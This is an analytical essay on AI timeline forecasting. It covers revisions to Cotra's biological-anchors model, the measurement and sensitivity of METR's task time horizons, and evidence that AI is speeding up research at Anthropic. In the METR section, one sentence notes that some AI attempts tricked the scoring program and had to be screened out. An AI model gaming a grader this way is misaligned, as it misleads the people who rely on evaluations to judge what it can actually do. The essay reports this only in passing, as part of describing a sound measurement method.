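Replacing Cotra's middle rate with the fastest one brings the date forward by 15 years. Using the published image-classifier result without her adjustment would bring it forward by seven years.

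When the target is about 40 doublings away, an error in the doubling rate shifts the forecast more than the choice of horizon length, the input that worried her most. The medium-horizon anchor requires 300 times as much compute as the short-horizon one, but this adds only about six years at 1.3 doublings a year. Moving from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one adds 13 years.

Alexander concludes that correcting the efficiency estimate alone would have brought the forecast very close to what people now expect. He writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a successor to her model in 2023, were both roughly right about spending and chip prices but assumed efficiency gains of about 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. He reports that putting Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

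The simplified version supports only part of this. Epoch AI also found that the compute available for training was growing 3.6-fold a year, while Cotra's long-run rates for prices and spending imply 1.9-fold growth. Correcting that growth alone makes the date 13 years earlier, moving it from 2051 to 2038, and correcting efficiency alone makes it 15 years earlier. Correcting both makes it 19 years earlier, in 2032. The separate shifts add up to more than the combined shift, so there is no single way to divide the 19 years between compute and efficiency.

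The 2030 date depends on a lower training requirement as well as faster growth in effective compute. *Takeoff speeds update*, which describes a February 2025 rerun of Davidson's model, raises annual growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold. It also cuts the training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³² FLOP, on the grounds that AI could already do something like 1% to 10% of the tasks in AI research. At 12-fold growth, that cut shortens the time needed to reach the requirement by almost four years.

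### The tournament's forecasts in the same model

The participants in the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, had answered questions similar to three of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into her model and kept her compute requirements unchanged. The chance that the necessary compute would be affordable fell to about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100, and the median moved to around 2090. (Their median of 2060 for "advanced AI" was a direct forecast and did not come from this model.)

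The participants were more optimistic than Cotra about efficiency, expecting the compute requirement to halve every 1.6 years. Their dates were later because they expected slower growth in spending and a slower fall in the price of compute. They expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 for Cotra once her later slowdown is included, and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years instead of 2.5. Spending accounted for more of the difference than any other factor. Many participants started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it believed that transformative AI was within reach.

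The superforecasters, who had the advantage of making their forecast two years after Cotra, predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. By 2023, companies had already spent more than that on a single run, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was still more than ten times the cost of the largest run to date, so in 2023 it was too early to say which forecast would be closer.

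The efficiency comparison is loose, since the tournament asked only about image classification and only up to 2030. To allow for this, an appendix to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* slows the superforecasters' rate by a factor of 1.7, the adjustment Cotra seems to have made. The output hardly changes, because slow growth in spending and slowly falling prices delay the date with or without this adjustment.

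The participants did not accept the model's conclusions even when it used their own numbers. With those inputs, it gave a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2070. But when the survey after the tournament asked the superforecasters directly for the chance of transformative AI by that year, their median answer was 3.75%. The survey required economic growth above 15% in a year, which may be a harder standard to meet than Cotra's. Some superforecasters presumably also doubted that affordable compute would be enough to produce transformative AI.

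### Why efficiency is hard to measure

Hernandez and Brown measure algorithmic progress most directly. They train models with old and new methods until the results are equally good, then compare the compute used. Doing this for the largest language models would mean repeating some of the most expensive computations ever made, for no commercial benefit. When Cotra looked for systematic measurements, she knew of only one other study, from 2013, which covered six fields and mostly predated modern machine learning. Its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

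The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the level of performance that researchers hold fixed. Alexander notes that later work found rates differing by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the savings available at that level, while more remained at the frontier. A forecast of transformative AI depends on the rate for a level of performance that no system has reached, and that rate can't be measured in advance.

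Without controlled experiments, analysts have to compare published models' scores, training compute and release dates. They count any improvement that added compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, analysts will underestimate how fast efficiency is rising, because they attribute some of the gains from better methods to compute. They will overestimate it if the best methods come from groups with little compute.

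Companies are also publishing less of the information needed for these forecasts. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast AI milestones from public records but couldn't connect compute with capability. He collected data on 62 systems up to August 12, 2026, and only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the model private, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon.

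Costa could draw a line through those seven, but he warns that it would not show whether compute, algorithms, data or a change in testing had caused the improvement. One of the 71 quantitative results in his collection concerned efficiency. He is the sole author and chose the systems for his own planned analysis. He describes them as a sample for auditing, not a census, so his percentages don't apply to AI systems in general. The missing figures for closed systems are still a serious problem, because the developers of those systems include the companies whose progress forecasters most want to predict. Someone who assumes the figures are missing at random will probably get the trend wrong.

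Changes to the tests also matter for any estimate that holds performance fixed. Costa compared the time horizons of seven systems on an older and a newer version of METR's tasks. Each doubling on the older version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the newer one. If that holds generally, switching to the newer version shortens the measured doubling time by 17% without any change in the AI. With so few systems, the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 28%.

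### The input or the framework

Alexander finds the history of the report encouraging. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute and from methods that make better use of it, as Cotra had assumed it would and many of her critics had denied. He thinks the report's structure was sound and that one bad number made its forecast wrong.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that multiplying rough guesses works when each is wrong by a factor of two or so, because errors in different directions partly cancel, but not when the person guessing has no real knowledge of one of the quantities. Averaging several such guesses doesn't help. The post's main example is the evolution anchor, which treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast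 date. The post replies that a process that produced the worm assumption gives no reason to trust the anchors in the middle.

The complaint about the anchors is fair, but it doesn't explain the late date. Changing the computing requirement by a factor of 300 shifts the simplified forecast by six years, so even large mistakes about brains matter less than the growth rates do.

The post has a stronger argument about reasoning models, which use additional compute after training. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly two and a half times as much as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. If GPT-5 was a full generation better, training compute explains little of the improvement. Defenders of the framework can attribute the rest to efficiency, but that would require a 40-fold gain in under two and a half years.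 This is well above a tripling every year, and the record up to 2020 gave forecasters no reason to expect it. If efficiency includes every improvement that compute doesn't explain, the framework can fit any history, but its forecasts are only as good as the guess about future efficiency gains.

A commenter on the post defends Cotra. He argues that extra thinking by reasoning models soon costs more than hiring a person, so it advanced progress by about two years without changing the longer trend. If he is right, reasoning models account for only a small part of an error of 15 or 20 years.

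Cotra's own revision also weakens the idea that a single input was to blame. In 2022 she moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040. According to a summary of her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), the main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training on short tasks, and surprisingly fast progress in the field. Most of the shift came from changing her mind about what was required, so the 2020 model could have produced a much earlier date without a faster efficiency rate. Another commenter on the 2026 post suspects that such reports tend to reach conclusions that won't shock the organization paying for them. That is hard to test, and Cotra had few measurements of efficiency to choose from.

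The record so far suggests that the forecast's date was too late mainly because of its growth rates, and that its framework made the error easy to miss. The forecast looked suitably uncertain because its estimates of the computation required ranged from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. But Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* points out that it used single fixed halving times for prices and efficiency. At the central estimate of the requirement, the simplified version with fixed rates gives a zero probability of arrival by 2036. Allowing a 25% chance that efficiency would triple every year would have raised that probability to 25%, with the same anchors and prices.

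Nobody can yet tell how accurate the forecast is. When Alexander says that the corrected model gives 2030, he is comparing it with forecasters' current beliefs, which the surveys show can change a lot in a year or two. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted, around the year 2000, that artificial general intelligence would arrive in the late 2020s. If it does, their predictions will have been more than 20 years closer than the median from Cotra's more careful approach, despite using far less data, though people remember those two predictions partly because they now look good.

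## Software engineering: the length of task AI can finish

Forecasts based on computing power depend on a guess about how much compute human-level work requires. In software engineering, forecasters can avoid that guess by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which tracks how long a task AI can finish now and how fast that length is growing. Several of the best-known current timelines use this method.

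### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, introduced the method. METR starts with a set of tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. The set behind its estimates for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

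METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and times them. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives a single very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Drew Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

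Next, the AI system attempts every task several times, usually six to eight. METR checks for attempts that tricked the scoring program, then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time, and *h* and β are the two numbers that make the curve match the system's results most closely. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

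horizon at *p* = *h* × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With those values, the curve predicts success on 81% of one-hour tasks and 22% of hundred-hour tasks. The hundred-hour prediction is an extrapolation, since none of the tasks was longer than 30 hours.

METR calculates the confidence interval by repeating the fit many times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. It then plots the horizons of leading systems on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

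A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person. When AI systems finish a task, they usually do so several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

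### Three versions of the doubling time

The first version of METR's chart, published in March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced it the following January, with more tasks and new estimates for 14 models. A third version, with many longer tasks, came out on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time that The Information, a technology news site, reported for this version.

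| Version | Tasks | Models in the trend | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | From GPT-2 (2019) to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | All since 2019, with old estimates for those before 2023 | 196 days |
| 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | New set with much longer tasks | Leading models, including GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 months |

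Part of the apparent near-doubling in the speed of progress in the table comes from the measurement. Using its old tasks and only models since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 165 days. Changing the starting year accounts for about half of the fall from 196 days to 131, and may reflect a real change of pace. The other half appeared when METR changed the tasks and retested mostly the same models. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

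The November figure is about 110 days. The 95% interval for January's 131 days ran from 107 to 161, so the pace may not have changed at all during 2026. (Newsroom America gives the original chart's rate as four months. That is close to METR's later figure for models since 2023, and the original rate was seven.)

Over a year, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3, one of 4.3 months by 6.9, and one of 3.6 months by 10. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, already put growth at tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, from a small share of their computing budgets. Once that share is large, spending on it can't keep growing so much faster than the whole budget. The November doubling time shows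 no slowdown yet.

### How far off one reading can be

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. The model's measured task length was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR attached its warning about measurements above 16 hours because only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

METR also had little evidence of how long its longest tasks take people. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other times are estimates. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November version are estimates too.

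Barry's note shows how much the result for a single model depends on choices in the analysis. His main example is Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h | Just over 2 h |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
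| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min | About 51 min |
| Private tasks, with the correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The second row is the strangest, because improving the model's results shortens its 50% horizon. Under the logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail a trivial task. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed one, and the curve could fit those failures only by becoming shallower along its whole length. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon gets shorter and the 80% horizon gets longer.

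The correction for human times addresses noise in the estimates of task length. In a note for METR, Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimated times fall within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the largest values tend to be overestimates. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of many of its longest tasks, and with it the ability of the systems that solve them. Barry is very uncertain about the size of this correction and can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

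The private tasks matter because a company could have trained a model on the public ones. Anthropic told METR it had not, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. The difference came almost entirely from five public tasks in AI research engineering, which this model was unusually good at. According to Barry, a handful of tasks can shift the result by hours.

Other choices would lengthen the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28% to 47%, since a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times alone suggest. Kwa explains in a January 2026 note for METR that it leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. He adds that using an ordinary average of the human times would lengthen the horizons by about 25%.

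The lowest figure in the table, 5 hours 20 minutes, is just inside METR's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. It is 1.2 doublings below the usual estimate, a delay of four months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or eight months if they double every seven.

### When the doubling time is reliable

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time was much more stable than the horizons, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error confined to the longest tasks changes the slope, but the effect is small over a long record. Kwa notes that METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, the true number of doublings would be 12.3, and the estimated doubling time would be 8% too short.

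Recent trends are more sensitive to errors in estimated task times. In METR's January estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which is 2.9 doublings short of a 40-hour week. If METR has overestimated the length of its week-long tasks by a factor of two, the true gap is 1.9 doublings, and a doubling time based on those two points is too short by about a third. Kwa reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, has warned that systematic errors in the estimated times of long tasks could have misled METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

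The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, also affects the recent trend. On METR's January tasks, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, reached about an hour, and Opus 4.5 followed in November 2025. The horizon doubled 3.6 times between the first two models, about once every 2.6 months, and 2.4 times between the last two, about once every 3.7 months. The first increase covered most of the flat stretch, so some of its speed may be an artifact of the scale. The first reasoning models also came out in that period, and three data points with wide uncertainty intervals aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Still, extending the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 means relying partly on doublings that may have been unusually easy.

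Nguyen and Fithian made better predictions by allowing for the flat stretch. They fitted their models to part of the data and tested them on tasks held back from the fit, where the new models beat the standard approach, on average, on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the new curves nearly coincide with the old ones, so the correction matters more for the earlier part of the trend than for the latest estimates.

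They also estimated each system's ability as a plain score, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, those scores matched METR's published horizons more closely than their own corrected horizons did. This suggests that the chart shows the relative ability of AI systems well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time for tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship could flatten again or become steeper, and a forecast for much longer tasks has to assume that it does neither.

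### Steady growth or acceleration

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss tested the trend more directly by fitting four growth curves to the results from version 1.1. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave different dates for when AI would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person one month or 125 years. Moss took the 125-year figure from discussion of the AI Futures Project's forecast for automated coding.

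| Shape of growth | One-month task | 125-year task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, which came out accelerating | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Leveling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Choosing between constant and quadratic growth moves the earlier date by 10 months and the later one by 31. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, but he could infer almost nothing about that date from METR's results. He acknowledges that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

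A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would favor constant growth or slight acceleration. Moss added the older results and found that the shapes still fitted about equally well, although a single smooth curve fitted poorly around a visible bend between the older and newer models. The dispute matters for long-range forecasts because, according to Kwa's note for METR, changing how quickly the doublings shorten in the AI Futures Project's model can move its date for an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

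Gregory Lewis objects to the question itself in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Saying that capability is accelerating requires a scale on which each step is an equal amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is an equal amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI, and the flat stretch suggests that hours of human work don't provide one. This is a good reason to distrust claims about how fast AI is becoming more intelligent. It doesn't rule out forecasting when the horizon will reach a stated length, because that requires only that a trend continue, however much improvement each doubling represents. But Moss's results show that several continuations fit the past trend.

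### The date for a 2,000-hour task

A person working full time does about 2,000 hours of work in a year. The arrival formula gives the date when AI can complete half of the software tasks of that length. The 2,000-hour target is 125 times the early Mythos reading of 16 hours, or 7 doublings away. For a later starting point, Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, or 40 hours. The target is 50 times that length, or 5.6 doublings away.

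| Doubling time | From 16 hours in May 2026 | From 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 25 months (June 2028) | 20 months (July 2028) |
| 4.3 months | 30 months (November 2028) | 24 months (November 2028) |
| 7 months | 49 months (June 2030) | 40 months (March 2030) |

The range widens when the starting level is also uncertain. Reaching the target takes 55 months from the bottom of the Mythos interval (8.5 hours) with a doubling time of seven months, and 19 months from the top (55 hours) with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The same measurement is therefore compatible with any date from December 2027 to December 2030, before allowing for acceleration, a slowdown or a mistake in the target.

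The November reading hardly changes the dates, which is mildly reassuring because two different sets of tasks led to similar answers. But "about a work week" is a rough figure. If it is off by a factor of two in either direction, which is typical of METR's past intervals, the range from November is 17 to 47 months.

METR's original forecast was later than any of these. In March 2025, it extrapolated from a doubling time of seven months and projected that the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. In January 2026, Kwa still listed that among the results he stood by. Getting from 40 hours to 167 requires only about two more doublings, which would take until June 2027 at the current rate or early 2028 at the original one. Even the later date is about two years ahead of the original forecast, because the horizon grew faster than the long-run trend between the two reports.

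The 2,000-hour target is also hard to define. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up and work in parallel. A 2,000-hour task must be a single connected piece of work, and most projects of that size involve other people. In METR's tests up to January, the AI worked alone from written instructions. Kwa asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or would have to do the whole project without feedback. METR had no tasks that could settle this, so two forecasters who agree on 2028 may be predicting different things.

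### What an 80% standard does

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, and requiring an 80% success rate shortens the horizon and delays the date. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was 3.4 doublings below the 50% one. If GPT-6 Astra has the same gap and the gap stays constant, the date for 2,000-hour tasks moves from July 2028 to July 2029 at 3.6 months per doubling. At seven months per doubling, it moves from March 2030 to early 2032.

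The size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also disputed. METR fits only two numbers per system, so its 80% horizon depends on results at all task lengths, including those failures on trivial tasks. One of Barry's alternatives corrects for noisy human times and assumes that every system fails 0.5% of the time on even the easiest tasks. This gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 4 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 25 minutes, a gap of 2.3 doublings. At the faster rate, that gap would delay the date by eight months instead of twelve.

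Moss argues for a larger gap. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so he distinguishes success on a task of average difficulty from average success over all tasks of that length. An 80% success rate is much harder to reach by the second standard, because the hardest tasks lower the average more than the easiest ones raise it. By that standard, Moss's model gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of less than one minute, while METR had reported about 15 minutes.

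METR researchers replied that their method already includes easy and hard tasks of each length, so its results should be closer to Moss's stricter measure than he had assumed. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed their method but not that it measured the same thing as his. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He guessed that Moss's result differed because Moss included tasks whose human times were only estimates, so errors in those estimates were counted as real differences in difficulty. If so, Moss's figure is too low, though it is hard to say by how much without better human times.

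Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. For Opus 4.6, the formula gives a 98% horizon of about one minute, but this extrapolates from a curve that already fits easy tasks badly. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon. Almost all of those tasks would have to be free of mistakes, because if 2% were broken, every system's 99% horizon would be zero.

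### Tasks that no program can score

In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. METR staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar set of rated arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

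The models are improving at the design task. A year earlier, METR had rated them "clearly below the bar", and it rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar was lower than what METR would need for its own research. Either way, a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from the two ratings, because they have no units and nobody knows how many more steps of that size separate a borderline design from a good one. Faisal adds that there are only a few judgment tasks, and quotes METR's Matt Putz on how hard such work is to quantify.

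The trend on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to progress on tasks that are harder to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Kwa points out that any task a program can grade could also serve as training material. METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overestimating performance on real work. METR also tends to choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which may favor the kinds of work where progress is fastest.

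AI's time horizon can be much shorter on other types of work, even when a program can check the result. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. That is a gap of five to seven doublings, or roughly two years at the November rate, if both kinds of work improve equally fast. Nguyen and Fithian's paper cites a 2026 study of economically relevant tasks in which the time a task takes people poorly predicted whether AI would succeed. On such work, a system may have no meaningful time horizon.

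Tests on ordinary office work give a similar impression. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

The horizon can also understate what AI can do. Cotra notes that AI agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons had suggested. Both projects were very well specified, and a compiler's output is easy to test. A forecaster might therefore expect AI to handle 2,000-hour projects of this kind before the dates in the table. The same forecaster might expect projects that depend on deciding what to build to come after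 those dates, though METR's results so far don't show how long after.

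## AI research: measuring progress inside the companies

AI research differs from the other jobs that AI might take over because automating it would change the rate of progress that every other forecast extends. The arrival formula treats the doubling time as fixed, but the doubling time will shrink if AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. A few companies hold the best evidence on whether this has begun. In autumn 2026, METR published what it could of an eleven-week study of Anthropic, and OpenAI published data on its own researchers. Forecasters have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the two.

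### One score from many benchmarks

Because benchmarks saturate, tracking a company's pace over several years requires a scale that remains useful longer than any single benchmark. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results on more than 40 benchmarks for this purpose.

Epoch assumes that each model has a capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

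score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model therefore scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Epoch chooses the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known results. Epoch can then place two models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, provided that other models were tested on both.

The results don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Epoch has to choose them. Adding 10 to every *C* and *D* changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every α. The choice doesn't affect comparisons of speed, because the ratio between two rates stays the same.

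Whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 0, 10 and 30 on an index. Progress looks twice as fast in the second year as in the first. If each score *s* is replaced with log₂(1 + *s*/10), the scores become 0, 1 and 2, and progress is steady. With 2^(*s*/10) − 1 instead, they become 0, 1 and 7, and progress is six times as fast in the second year. All three scales rank the models in the same order.

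On Epoch's curve, each extra point of capability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, which is some reason to prefer Epoch's scale. But a different S-shaped curve might fit the results about as well and stretch the scale unevenly. This is a more practical form of Lewis's objection to claims of acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) gives a partial answer, suggesting that a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. If so, "twice as fast" at least has a definite meaning, which is that the time horizon's doubling time has halved. dprkay also suspects that the index may tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do.

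Companies also calculate the index themselves, which lets them include unreleased models. Anthropic calls its version AECI, and OpenAI has one too.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The fieldwork for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) ran from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic, though it gave them free use of its models for the work. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models. They dated each unreleased model from when most employees got access, so that it could be placed on the same timeline as public models.

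METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, and the baseline is Anthropic's progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous and that the range of 1.3 to 3 times reflects judgment as well as statistics. The main public measurement compares the slope of AECI since October 2025 with the slope before then. The estimate varies with the analysis. Two of the figures below come from dprkay, who redrew METR's chart, and a third comes from Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares that third figure with METR's result.

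| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| A one-time jump with Claude Mythos, then a new slope (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| The same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later (dprkay) | 1.69 |

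The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of scale, which matters more. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted about equally well, and under one of them the speed-up is only 10%. The public benchmark data therefore show that Anthropic probably sped up, but not by how much.

METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

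METR also relied on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

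Small differences around a factor of two matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. An index whose slope ratio varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of scale is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

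### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's employees had no consensus on AI's share. One said hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas.

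A rival explanation is that most of the acceleration came from a change in training. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that was still running in November 2026, points out that the ECI trend for the leading models had already steepened once, in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The slope roughly doubled, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. The slope for Anthropic's models didn't change in 2024, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reasoning training, and Anthropic began later. Nobody attributed the 2024 acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of that time were too weak.

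This fits the other public evidence fairly well. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found in April 2026 to reasoning models. METR's figure is lower when all developers are included, which would also be expected if a competitor had made the same change earlier, because part of the speed-up would then fall in the baseline period. METR also agrees that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

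The two explanations agree on the current speed but lead to different forecasts. A one-time change in training would raise the slope once, after which it would stay constant. If AI assistance is the cause, better models should speed up research further, and the slope should keep rising. Mowshowitz argues that the newest internal models are evidence against a single jump with Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. But nostalgebraist also expects a steeper line after the bend, so those models are not evidence against nostalgebraist's view.

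### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

If AI did double Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it, at roughly ten. She now works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

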